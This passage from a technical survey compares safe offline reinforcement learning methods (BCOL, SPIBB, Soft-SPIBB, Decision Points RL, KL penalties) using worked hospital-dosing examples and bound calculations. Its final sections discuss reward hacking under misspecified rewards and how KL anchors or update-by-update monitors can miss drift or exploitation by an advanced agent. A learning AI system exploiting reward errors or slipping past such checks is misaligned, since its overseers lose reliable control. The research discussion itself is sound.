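In the example with B = 2, Select compares 2 with 10 at s0 and follows μ̂. At s1 it compares 10 with 0 and departs, and it does the same at s3. The agent need not use the whole budget. In the six maze tasks, where B was 50, Liu and colleagues found that it made between 20 and 46 departures on average. Planning at run time also helped, since making the same number of departures at random steps lowered the scores.

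The printed formulas count the remaining departures inconsistently. Training adjusts π(·|s, b) to maximise Q(s, b, a), the value of action a if b departures remain afterwards. But a departure made with b left leaves only b − 1, and Select evaluates it using b − 1.

Suppose the doctors always give a low dose worth 1 point, and one departure is left. A medium dose would earn 3 points. A high dose would earn nothing by itself but would make a further departure worth 10. The policy for b = 1 proposes the high dose, because it is worth 10 if another departure remains. Select evaluates it with none remaining, gets a value of 0, and follows the doctors, so the agent misses the 3 points from the medium dose. Using π(·|s, b − 1) would avoid this. The mismatch probably matters less with large budgets, since one extra departure will seldom change the best action.

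### Whether the policy can exceed its budget

Liu and colleagues claim that the policy never exceeds its budget in use, which is true by construction if we count departures from μ̂. The budget starts at B and falls by one whenever the action comes from π, and at zero Select always returns μ̂. Errors in Q can make the policy depart at poorly chosen steps, but never more than B times.

However, the objective limits departures from μ, and the cloned policy μ̂ will almost never match μ's probabilities exactly. By the strict definition, nearly every step at which the agent follows μ̂ therefore counts as a departure from μ. The agent could exceed a budget of ten departures by step 11 of a 1,000-step episode.

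Total variation is a more useful measure of the discrepancy, since it is the probability that an action from μ̂ differs from one from μ when the two are drawn together so as to match as often as possible. If it is 0.02 in every state, about 20 of the 990 actions that follow μ̂ will differ from μ's. That is twice the budget, although most of these differences may be harmless.

The discrepancy may also be larger after a departure. Behaviour cloning trains μ̂ only on states in the log, but an unusual dose can bring a patient into a state that the doctors rarely or never saw. The agent then follows μ̂ where μ̂ is an extrapolation. The agent's Q values are no more reliable there, so Select cannot dependably detect the problem.

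Cloning errors are a known weakness of methods that need an explicit estimate of μ, and the survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) warns that they can reduce overall performance. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gave the first theoretical guarantees for improving on a baseline estimated from the log. In its experiments, however, the soft method of Nadjahi and colleagues had a higher average return than the true baseline with every cloned policy tested, though its 10th-percentile return was slightly lower than the baseline's. That method limits changes according to how much data supports them, so the result does not show that BCOL would tolerate cloning errors equally well.

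A hospital could make the count exact by letting its doctors decide whenever Select does not depart. It would still need μ̂ to calculate the value of following their decisions. An error in μ̂ could then put a departure in the wrong place, but it could not cause extra departures.

### How this differs from one-step reinforcement learning

One-step reinforcement learning limits the number of training rounds. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* describes offline training as a loop of K rounds, each of which estimates the Q function of the current policy and then uses those values to improve the policy. A one-step method sets K = 1. It clones μ, estimates Q^μ and improves the policy once, so it only has to evaluate μ.

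That single improvement applies in every state. One version draws M doses from μ̂ and gives the one with the highest estimated value. With M = 10, it could depart at all 20 decisions of a hospital stay. A dose must be among the ten draws to be given, so it can be at most ten times as likely as under μ̂. This is a ratio limit of the kind discussed earlier, and over 20 decisions it allows a sequence of doses to become up to 10^20 times as likely.

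The four-state example also shows a difference in planning. Under μ, reaching s3 is worth nothing because μ does not collect the 10 points there. A one-step method therefore departs at s0 but assigns equal value to departing and following μ at s1. If it breaks the tie in favour of μ, it earns 2 points. After a second round of training, its values would include the 10 points that the improved policy earns at s3, and the return would rise to 12. BCOL with B = 2 earns 10 points because its values already account for later departures.

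With B = 1, BCOL is closer to the one-step method. It evaluates a departure with Q(s, 0, a), which is Q^μ, and also plans when to depart. With a larger budget, BCOL takes maxima over values that already contain maxima, so both useful information and errors can propagate further.

Whether one-step training helps depends on the data. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* compared it with a fully iterative version of the same method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On logs from a moderately good policy, the one-step version scored 55.6 and the iterative version 47.4. On logs of random behaviour, the scores were 6.9 and 16.3. The paper attributes this difference to the random data's broad coverage, which reduces the errors and so makes it worthwhile to pass rewards back through more rounds.

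Implicit Q-learning (IQL) plans over many steps without evaluating actions outside the log. Liu and colleagues group it with one-step methods because they regard both as built on SARSA estimates of Q^μ, and say BCOL's budget cannot be added to either. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes IQL as learning from the equation for the best achievable value, whereas one-step training evaluates only μ. Neither method counts how often the finished policy departs from logged behaviour.

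Choi and colleagues provide direct evidence that limits on training differ from limits on behaviour. They split TD3+BC's improvement into up to four stages, each penalising distance from the previous stage's policy. A larger step size in a stage gives Q more weight relative to that penalty. When the step sizes totalled more than 1.5 and at most 10, four stages averaged 79.9 points, compared with 41.9 for a single stage with the same total. Most of the gain was present after the first of the four stages, which used a quarter of the total step size and supplied the actions for the Q targets. The final policy scored only 9.1 points higher than the first stage's policy. In a separate comparison, the multi-stage method's Q targets used actions closer to the logged ones than ordinary TD3+BC's did, but its final policy's actions were farther from them.

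## Tying the limit to the amount of data

BCOL can use all its allowed departures on doses that the log barely covers. Three other methods prevent this by counting N(s, a), the number of times action a occurs in state s in the log, and letting the new policy change less where the count is lower. SPIBB keeps the probability of a rare action at its value under μ, while Soft-SPIBB permits small changes to it. Decision Points RL never recommends a rare action and leaves the decision to the doctors wherever it finds no well-tested improvement.

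### SPIBB: copying μ where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced SPIBB for tasks with a finite number of states and actions. It needs the log, the true μ and a threshold N∧, and it builds the new policy in four steps:

1. Estimate a model of the task from the log, using the average reward and the frequency of each next state after every action.
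2. In each state, copy μ(a|s) for every action with fewer than N∧ records.
3. Give the rest of the probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.
4. Recalculate the values of the new policy in the model, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

The state in the earlier table has 600 low doses, 300 medium and 100 high. With N∧ = 200, the high dose keeps its probability of 10%, however high its estimated value. The remaining 90% goes to the low or the medium dose, depending on which has the higher estimate. With N∧ = 400, only the low dose reaches the threshold. The medium and high doses keep their probabilities, which leaves the low dose with the same 60% as before, so π equals μ in that state.

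SPIBB's backup averages over the rare actions, as SARSA does, and takes a maximum over the common ones, as Q-learning does. BCOL also switches between an average and a maximum, but the choice depends on the remaining budget.

The performance difference lemma shows why copying the behaviour policy μ helps. At each step, the learned policy π has an expected advantage over μ of Σ_a (π(a|s) − μ(a|s)) Q^μ(s, a). If π gives an action the same probability as μ does, that action contributes zero to the sum, even if its estimated value is badly wrong.

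Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return falls short of μ's by at most

4V_max/(1 − γ) × √((2/N∧) × log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − (the improvement that the model predicts).

V_max is the largest absolute value a return can have, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N∧ = 10, the part before the minus sign is about 181 V_max. No policy can lose more than 2V_max, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing that part to 0.1 V_max would require an N∧ of about 33 million.

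Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of about 5 to 20 in their main experiments, so the evidence for SPIBB's safety at those settings is empirical. In one test, they trained policies on 100,000 random datasets from a 5-by-5 grid, where μ scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, and measured the average score of the worst 1% of policies. Unrestricted planning in the estimated model beat μ on average, but its worst policies did far worse than μ, at times even with large logs. μ took some actions so rarely that a large log still contained only one or two examples, and a lucky outcome made such an action look excellent. SPIBB's worst policies matched or beat μ, except for a slight shortfall with low thresholds and ten-episode logs.

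SPIBB's benefit depended on how good μ was. In random tasks with 50 states and a nearly optimal μ, SPIBB and a close variant were the only methods that Laroche and colleagues judged safe. When μ was poor, unrestricted planning was also safe, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs.

The variant may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. It has no guarantee, yet it did better than SPIBB in most of these experiments. Laroche and colleagues think this is because μ tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the rare ones are often bad. When they used logs of random behaviour instead, the original SPIBB did slightly better.

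SPIBB was also tested with a neural network on a simulated helicopter, where states are continuous and exact counts do not exist. N(s, a) was instead estimated from the number of nearby states in which the log contained the same action. Over 300 runs, every count threshold from 1 upwards raised the average return above that of the behaviour policy μ, but the worst 10% of runs improved on μ only at thresholds of about 8 or higher.

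### Soft-SPIBB: an error budget in every state

With N∧ = 200, SPIBB treats 199 records like none, and 200 like 20,000. Soft-SPIBB replaces the threshold with the uncertainty-weighted limit of Nadjahi and colleagues, in which ε acts as an error budget for each state. The error term in that limit is

e(s, a) = √((2/N(s, a)) × log(2|S||A|/δ)),

which bounds the error in the action's estimated value as a fraction of V_max.

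For 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the error term is about 0.129 for an action with 1,000 records and 1.29 for one with 10. When the policy moves probability from one action to another, both actions' error terms count towards the limit ε, because one action loses what the other gains. With ε = 0.1, the policy can therefore move 0.1/(0.129 + 0.129), or about 39%, between two actions with 1,000 records each, but only 0.1/(0.129 + 1.29), or about 7%, from an action with 1,000 records to one with 10.

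Nadjahi and colleagues bound the loss relative to μ by εV_max/(1 − γ), under a condition discussed below. The table shows this bound at γ = 0.95.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest move between two actions with 1,000 records each | 39% | 1.9% |
| Largest move from an action with 1,000 records to one with 10 | 7% | 0.35% |
| Loss that the bound allows | 2V_max | 0.1 V_max |

No policy can lose more than 2V_max, so the bound is uninformative at ε = 0.1. It is informative at ε = 0.005, but then a policy can hardly change a decision based on 1,000 records. To switch completely from one action to another, it would need about 2.7 million records of each.

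An exact solution is slow to compute, so Nadjahi and colleagues also designed a faster approximation. It moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error. It repeats this until it has used up the budget or has no better action left. Suppose one action is worth 3 points more than the worst action and has 10 records, while another is worth 1 point more and has 1,000 records. If their errors are 1.29 and 0.129, the gains per unit of error are 3/1.29 = 2.3 and 1/0.129 = 7.8, so the action with more records receives the probability.

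In random tasks with 50 states, the approximation performed better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst cases. Its worst 0.1% of policies performed slightly worse than μ only when μ was close to optimal and the log contained fewer than 20 episodes. These results used ε = 2, for which the bound is 40V_max.

### The gap in Soft-SPIBB's safety proof

Besides staying within the error budget, π must meet a second condition for the bound in the table to hold: in every state, the actions π chooses must have, on average, at least as high an estimated Q^μ as the actions μ chooses. Soft-SPIBB meets this condition if it stops after one round of improvement, but the full algorithm runs many rounds and does not enforce it. For the full algorithm, Nadjahi and colleagues relied on a different theorem, which assumes that uncertainty grows slowly along an episode. The expected error term at the next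 step must be at most κ times the current one, for some κ below 1/γ.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption fails in very simple tasks. Suppose an action has 1,000 records and leads to one of two states with equal probability. Each state then has about 500 records, so the error term is about √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of less than about 1.05. Two equally likely next states are enough to violate the assumption for any γ above 0.71, and with n equally likely next states the factor is at least √n.

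Scholl and colleagues also searched the random tasks that Nadjahi and colleagues used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of μ and log that satisfied the assumption everywhere. The assumption is likely to fail often, because episodes branch and their records spread over more and more states. The full algorithm therefore has no proof of safety, although it performed well in experiments.

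The proof of the other bound has a flaw too. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns averages of independent samples, to Q values calculated from a model. Scholl and colleagues know of no way to justify this step. They estimate Q^μ(s, a) instead as the average of the returns that followed action a in the log, and they add the missing condition to the algorithm, so that every round of improvement has to satisfy

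Σ_a π(a|s) Q̂(s, a) ≥ Σ_a μ(a|s) Q̂(s, a) in every state.

The corrected proof starts from the performance difference lemma and splits Q^μ into the estimate Q̂ and its error. The added condition ensures that the Q̂ term never lowers the return. The error budget limits the loss from the error term to εG_max in any one state, and the discount weights sum to at most 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ. G_max is the largest absolute return that a single episode could produce, so the figures in the table still apply with G_max in place of V_max. The proof also needs independent returns for each state and action, which several visits to the same state within one episode do not provide.

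In their main comparison, Scholl and colleagues used the settings that performed best, which for the corrected method were δ = 1 and an ε of 1 or 2. With δ = 1, the guarantee is empty because it holds only with a probability of at least zero. At such settings, the corrected method did almost as well as Soft-SPIBB. A relaxed version, which limits only increases in an action's probability, did best in the family but has no guarantee.

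Scholl and colleagues then repeated the test with settings that made the guarantee meaningful. The task, Wet Chicken, has 25 states and 5 actions. A boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. μ scored 29.5, the best policy scores 43.1, and ε = 0.01 guaranteed at least 21.5. After 10,000 logged steps, the worst 1% of the trained policies averaged 29.7, barely above μ. After a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error term that also uses the variance of the returns. The guarantee held in every run, although it had to hold in only 99% of them, so it was probably looser than necessary. For the same guarantee, Scholl and colleagues put SPIBB's threshold at 1.8 million records for each action in each state (their formula gives nearer 2.1 million), and they left SPIBB out of the test.

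DUIPI did better with the same million steps. Its worst 1% averaged 38.0, and its guarantee was 37.6. DUIPI subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated value instead of restricting the policy directly. But its guarantee assumes that the values are normally distributed and ignores correlations between them. In the main comparison, such penalties usually produced higher averages, but restricting the policy gave better worst-case results when data were scarce.

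### Decision Points RL: changing little and deferring otherwise

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, proposed a stricter rule. An action qualifies in state s only if it has at least N∧ records and its estimated value under μ is at least the average for the state:

N(s, a) ≥ N∧ and Q̂^μ(s, a) ≥ V̂^μ(s).

A state with at least one qualifying action is a decision point, and the policy must choose a qualifying action there. In every other state it defers to the doctors.

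Suppose patients in the state with 1,000 records earned an average of 12 points after a low dose, 15 after a medium dose and 18 after a high dose. The overall average is 0.6 × 12 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 18 = 13.5. With N∧ = 200, only the medium dose has enough records and a better-than-average score, so the policy recommends it. With N∧ = 400, only the low dose has enough records, and it is worse than average, so the policy defers.

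If several actions qualify, the algorithm plans ahead to choose between them. It treats the time between decision points as one long step during which the doctors choose the actions. A version for continuous states counts similar patients within a fixed distance but does not plan beyond the current decision.

Because the estimates are averages of whole returns, an action can qualify even if it leads to poorly covered states. Suppose 500 patients received a medium dose and then went on to 500 different states. The log has almost no data on each of those states, but it records 500 outcomes of the dose. A method that subtracts a penalty for each rare state may reject the dose. In a simulated task with this pattern, Sharma and colleagues found that such a method did poorly in its worst runs even with relatively large logs.

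Their guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

V_max/(1 − γ) × √((1/N∧) × log(C/δ)),

where C is the number of state and action pairs with at least N∧ records. (The last line of the proof has 2N∧ in place of N∧, but the step before it supports only the weaker version above.) Deferring costs nothing relative to μ. A qualifying action looks at least as good as μ, so its true value is unlikely to be much lower.

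The next table compares the three bounds for 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. It shows how many records each action needs before a policy may switch to it completely, if the loss must not exceed 5% of the range of possible returns. SPIBB's figure leaves out the predicted improvement, Soft-SPIBB's assumes the corrected method, and Decision Points RL's assumes that all 100 state-action pairs reach the threshold.

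| Method | Records needed per action |
|---|---|
| SPIBB | 33 million |
| Soft-SPIBB, corrected | 2.7 million |
| Decision Points RL | 1.2 million |

SPIBB needs the most records because its proof covers errors in the whole model, which the algorithm uses to evaluate one new policy after another. The proofs for the other two methods cover only the values of μ. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that their bound depends on C, not on the total number of states and actions. This makes little difference here because C is inside a logarithm. If only 10 of the 100 pairs reached the threshold, the requirement would still be about 850,000 records.

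Sharma and colleagues also tested the continuous version on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The actions were 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the training data came from 500 stays. With N∧ = 50, the policy deferred more than 95% of the time. Of the policies they compared, only this one had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own. The estimate comes from logged data, and no patient received the recommended treatment. However, the policy recommended few enough changes that a doctor could review each one.

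### When μ is only an estimate

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB need μ's probabilities, which a hospital does not have. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* replaces them with the frequencies in the log and adds a term to the bound for the resulting error:

2R_max/(1 − γ) × √((3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′))/(2n)).

R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step, and n is the number of logged episodes. The probability that the guarantee fails rises by 2δ′. With 25 states, 4 actions, δ′ = 0.025 and 1,000 episodes, the term is 79% of R_max/(1 − γ), the largest return possible. Reducing it to 10% takes about 63,000 episodes. A higher N∧ or a smaller ε does not help, because even a policy that copies the estimate exactly may do worse than the doctors.

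The loss was smaller in experiments. In random tasks with 50 states, both methods had slightly higher average returns with the estimated μ than with the true one. With small logs, however, SPIBB's worst results fell to about the level of the estimated policy's. The loss was clearer in the helicopter task, where the true μ scored 2.27. The table gives average returns, with the share of runs that beat μ in brackets.

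| Version of μ | SPIBB, 3,000 records | Soft-SPIBB, 3,000 records | SPIBB, 10,000 records | Soft-SPIBB, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True μ | 2.85 (93%) | 2.99 (99%) | 3.34 (99%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Cloned by a neural network | 2.29 (58%) | 2.48 (76%) | 2.97 (97%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Estimated from similar states | 2.23 (51%) | 2.66 (79%) | 2.75 (93%) | 3.45 (98%) |

On the smaller logs, the cloned policies scored only 1.47 and 1.22, so both methods recovered much of the performance lost through cloning. But on these logs SPIBB beat the true μ in little more than half of the runs, which is far from a high-probability improvement.

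Sharma and colleagues found a larger effect in a 10-by-10 grid. Their simulated expert was optimal except in a few states, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. SPIBB's worst results got much worse when it had to estimate μ, and Decision Points RL did better without access to μ. Decision Points RL avoids the problem during training because it never copies μ, and when it defers in use, the doctors make the decision themselves. Estimating the new policy's value from logs can still require μ's probabilities.

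### Using known structure to need less data

A log may contain more evidence about an action than the records of that action alone. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, consider tasks in which the same unknown probability governs several situations. In a hospital, an infusion pump might fail equally often whatever the patient's state. If an analyst knows which state-action pairs share all their outcome probabilities, SPIBB can pool their records. A hundred such pairs with 400 records each are then treated as having 40,000 records each. SPIBB's guarantee still applies, because pooling combines repetitions of the same experiment.

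They also remove actions before looking at any data. One technique calculates the value of each state twice, first as if the best possible outcome always occurred and then as if the worst always did. The true value lies between the two, whatever the probabilities are. These bounds can prove that an optimal policy would never choose a particular action, so no data on that action is needed. A slower technique uses a logic solver to check the probability formulas directly and can eliminate more actions.

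Engelen and colleagues report that their techniques cut the data requirement by several orders of magnitude across five test environments. They also cite a newer form of SPIBB's bound that replaces 2^|S| with a term in |S|²|A|², which would lower the 33 million records in the example to about 18 million. These reductions depend on knowing the structure correctly. If a drug acts differently in older patients, pooling their records with those of younger patients gives a precise but incorrect probability estimate.

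### Evidence limits and departure limits

A limit based on the number of records does not restrict how many decisions a policy can change, so SPIBB may change all 20 decisions of a hospital stay if the log covers them well. Counting records identifies which changes are defensible, while planning with a budget for departures selects those that would be worth most if the estimates were right.

The four-state example from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose a departure at s1 now loses 1 point, the doctors depart 1% of the time in every state, and the log is large enough for every action to reach the threshold. If the doctors choose every later action, a departure at s1 is worth about −0.9 points, because they seldom collect the 10 points available at s3. Decision Points RL therefore rules it out, departs only at s0 and earns 2 points. BCOL with B = 2 would depart at s1 and s3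 and earn about 9. SPIBB, which plans with the whole model and has no budget, would depart three times and earn 11.

A hospital could apply both limits by letting BCOL depart only to actions that qualify under Decision Points RL and leaving every other decision to the doctors. The total loss would then be at most B times the largest loss from one departure. With B = 3, the factor 1/(1 − γ) = 20 in the bound of Sharma and colleagues would become 3, and the same guarantee would need about 27,000 records per action instead of 1.2 million. This calculation combines results from separate papers, neither of which tests such a policy. The policy would also miss the 9 points in the example, because the departure at s1 does not qualify.

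## Limiting divergence at every step instead

BCOL and the methods based on record counts forbid some changes. Most offline algorithms instead allow a change in any state but subtract a penalty that grows with the change's distance from the logged behaviour.

### A penalty on the distance between actions

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, created TD3+BC by adding a single term to TD3. They matched the best offline methods of the time with less than half the computation, and by 2023 TD3+BC was, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the standard baseline. Its policy outputs one action π(s) per state. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training minimises

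−λ E[Q(s, π(s))] + E[‖π(s) − a‖²],

where a is the logged action and λ is the weight on estimated value.

Suppose the doctors' doses in some state average 5 units, and the estimated value rises by g points per extra unit. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a dose of 5 + λg/2. With λ = 1, a slope of 0.2 moves the dose to 5.1 and a slope of 4 moves it to 7. The squared distance is close to zero for tiny changes, so the policy shifts the dose at least slightly wherever the estimated slope is nonzero. BCOL would count each of these shifts as a departure.

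Choi and colleagues show that this penalty pulls the policy towards the mean of the logged actions. The average squared distance from the policy's action to the logged actions equals its squared distance to their mean plus their variance, which the policy cannot affect. If half the doctors gave 2 units and half gave 8, the penalty is smallest at 5 units, even though no doctor gave that dose.

### The KL-regularised policy

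For policies that assign probabilities, the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖μ) = Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)).

It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π uses an action that μ never takes. In each state the policy maximises

Σ_a π(a|s) A(s, a) − β KL(π‖μ),

where A is the estimated advantage and a larger β means a stronger penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. We add a multiplier c for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each action to zero:

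A(s, a) − β(log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) + 1) + c = 0.

Solving for π gives

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is μ with each action reweighted by its exponentiated advantage.

In the state with 1,000 records, the average returns were 12, 15 and 18 points after a low, medium and high dose, so the advantages are −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5.

| Policy | Low | Medium | High |
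|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| β = 10 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| β = 3 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| β = 1 | 1% | 13% | 86% |

The formula also exponentiates errors in the estimated reward. Overestimating the high dose by 3 points multiplies its weight by 2.7 at β = 3 and by 20 at β = 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that when two options are equally likely under the reference policy, their relative probability in the solution depends only on their estimated rewards, whether or not those estimates are right. Like the plain distance limits discussed earlier, the formula does not account for the number of records.

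IQL and similar methods approximate this policy by cloning the logged actions with weights exp(A/β), a technique known as advantage-weighted regression. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar et al., 2026) shows that the variance of its updates depends exponentially on the error in the advantage. The paper's own method follows the gradient of Q, as TD3+BC does, and the variance of its updates grows only linearly with the variance of the value error. Programmers usually cap the exponential weights, but training then no longer distinguishes between actions whose weights reach the cap.

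Conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies the penalty to the value estimates. Its training loss includes the Q-values of actions the current policy proposes minus those of logged actions. Reducing this difference lowers the values of unsupported actions, so the policy is less likely to choose them. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) establishes an equivalence between CQL and explicit limits on the policy.

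### The case against a uniform penalty

Liu and colleagues object that these methods penalise distance equally in all states. A strong penalty prevents the few changes that matter, while a weak one permits small departures in every state, whose effects compound over the episode.

Suppose the doctors make 20 independent decisions, and at each one they give the usual dose 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time. At one decision, the alternative is worth 5 points more than the usual dose. At the other 19, it looks 1 point better but is 1 point worse. The table shows how often each policy gives the alternative and how its return compares with the doctors'.

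| Limit | At the important decision | At each of the other 19 | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 5 | 23% | 12% | +0.3 |
| KL, β = 2 | 58% | 15% | +1.3 |
| KL, β = 1 | 94% | 23% | +1.7 |
| KL, β = 0.5 | almost 100% | 45% | −2.2 |
| BCOL, B = 1 | 100% | 10% | +4.5 |
| BCOL, B = 20 | 100% | 100% | −12.6 |

BCOL with B = 1 does far better than the KL policy at any value of β in the table. But the example suits BCOL, because one estimated gain stands out and happens to be correct. With B = 20, BCOL does far worse than any of the KL policies, because it switches completely wherever the estimated gain is positive.

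The KL policies also change most where the estimated gain is largest, so a uniform β does not spread the changes evenly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case in language models rewarded only for their final answer. A KL penalty summed over every word favours changing the answer and leaving the reasoning before it almost untouched. This was a problem in that case because the reward measured agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, which can be wrong.

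The exact KL solution does limit how far the policy can move from μ, which qualifies the other objection of Liu and colleagues, that a training penalty guarantees no particular distance in use. If the estimated advantages average zero under μ, then Z(s) is at least 1, so no action becomes more than exp(A_max/β) times as likely as under μ, where A_max is the largest estimated advantage. With A_max = 4.5 and β = 3, that factor is about 4.5. Overestimating A_max by a further 6 points would raise it to 33, so the limit is loosest when the estimates are most inflated. A trained network only approximates the exact solution, and the training penalty covers logged states, not the unfamiliar ones that the new policy may reach.

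A KL penalty can still make learning from a log easier. The KL-regularised optimum only takes actions that have some probability under μ, and *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves that an algorithm can learn this optimum from μ's data without further assumptions about coverage. A long horizon or a small β can greatly increase the data required.

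### Penalties that vary by state

Unlike a count of departures, a distance penalty needs no budget and no rule for what qualifies as a departure. This suits continuous doses, which almost never match the logged ones exactly. The penalty is negligible for a change from 5 units to 5.01 and very large for a change from 5 to 50.

*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* varies the strength of the penalty for diverging from the logged behaviour by state. In each state, the algorithm compares the probability that the learned policy gives to the logged actions with a threshold, and adjusts the penalty accordingly. It sets the threshold automatically from the learned policy's distribution.

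Keswani and colleagues vary the objective instead. Their method, FOCAL, estimates for each state whether any policy starting there could satisfy the safety constraints. If one could, training raises the estimated reward. If not, it reduces the estimated violation. In both cases, a penalty keeps the action close to the logged one. Once deployed, the policy samples from a narrower range of actions as the estimated danger rises. FOCAL met the cost limits on every task they tested. However, its danger estimates come from the same log as its value estimates, so they may also be wrong in poorly covered states.

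These methods weaken the objection to uniform penalties, but neither caps the number of departures in an episode. Liu and colleagues report higher total benchmark scores for BCOL than for TD3+BC or CQL, though they did not test it against either newer method.

### Several small steps and cumulative drift

Another way to soften the trade-off is to take several small steps, each penalised for its distance from the previous policy. Choi and colleagues did this with a four-stage version of TD3+BC, which they trained four times per setting on three simulated robots with three logs each. At medium step sizes, it scored almost twice as high as ordinary TD3+BC.

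Much of that gap arises because TD3+BC does badly when its step size is too large. Choi and colleagues also chose each method's best step size on two robots and tested it on the third. TD3+BC averaged 74.8 in this test and four stages averaged 78.4, though TD3+BC did better on HalfCheetah.

The gain doesn't seem to come from moving the anchor either. In a control experiment, every later stage was anchored to the first stage's policy instead of to the policy from the stage just before it. Compared with this control, moving the anchor changed the average score by −0.73 points, with a 95% interval from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect ranged from a gain of 24.9 points on one Hopper log to a loss of 32.8 on one HalfCheetah log. The gain more likely comes from the cautious first stage, since most of it was already present after that stage.

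Moving the anchor changes where a policy can end up. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a point starts at (1, 1) and moves to reduce ½x₁² + x₂². One penalised step of size h takes it to (1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h)), while two steps of size 1 take it to (1/4, 1/9). No single penalty strength leads to the same place, because a single step reaches 1/4 in the first coordinate only with h = 3, which gives 1/7 in the second.

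For safety, this means that a limit measured from the latest policy does not limit the distance from the original log. The KL formula makes the drift easy to calculate. If the estimated advantages stay the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(A/β) again, so after i rounds

π_i(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp(iA(s, a)/β).

After i rounds, the result is the same as a single round with the penalty reduced to β/i. In the dosing example with β = 3, the probability of a high dose rises from 10% to 34%, 66%, 86% and 95% over four rounds. Each round's policy has a KL divergence of at most 0.30 from the previous one, but the final policy's divergence from μ is 2.02. A monitor that checked only the latest update would show the changes getting smaller each time.

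The original log matters because the value estimates come from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same reason for anchoring language models to their initial policy: a reward model trained on that policy's outputs may be inaccurate on other outputs. *ARMOR* (2026) instead tested resetting the anchor to the best language model so far, and found that a KL penalty was not enough to keep training both stable and improving. A very strong penalty suppressed all changes alike. With a weaker penalty, the model could collapse onto a few shortcuts already present in the anchor.

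An algorithm that works in stages can avoid unlimited drift by also enforcing a fixed maximum distance from μ̂ at every stage. BCOL would need a similar safeguard if a hospital retrained it repeatedly and treated each deployed policy as the new μ. With B = 1, all 20 decisions of a stay could change after 20 updates. Each of the hospital's new logs would, however, record the results of the previous change, whereas the four stages in the experiment all reused the same log.

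### When the reward itself is wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the reward is correct and only its estimated long-term value is uncertain. If the reward omits something important, even a perfect Q function leads the policy to the wrong behaviour. There is fairly strong evidence that a KL penalty helps in this case, at least compared with no limit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that language models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a policy can exploit the wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward.

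The hedge fails if the reward has rare but enormous errors. Suppose a new policy raises the probability of an outcome from one in a million under μ to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, although the outcome has become 10,000 times as likely. If the reward overrates that outcome by 10,000 points, the policy gains 100 points on average with almost no penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are relatively common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. With light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty leads to more useful policies. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, though they warn that future ones may not be.

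The penalty can also fail when μ is estimated. If μ̂ gives a probability of 0.1% to a dose that no doctor would ever give, always giving that dose has a KL divergence from μ̂ of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At β = 1, overestimating the dose's value by 10 points outweighs the penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that limiting KL divergence from a predictive model of a trusted policy is unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent. Cohen and colleagues consider current systems too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found signs of it when they trained a language model.

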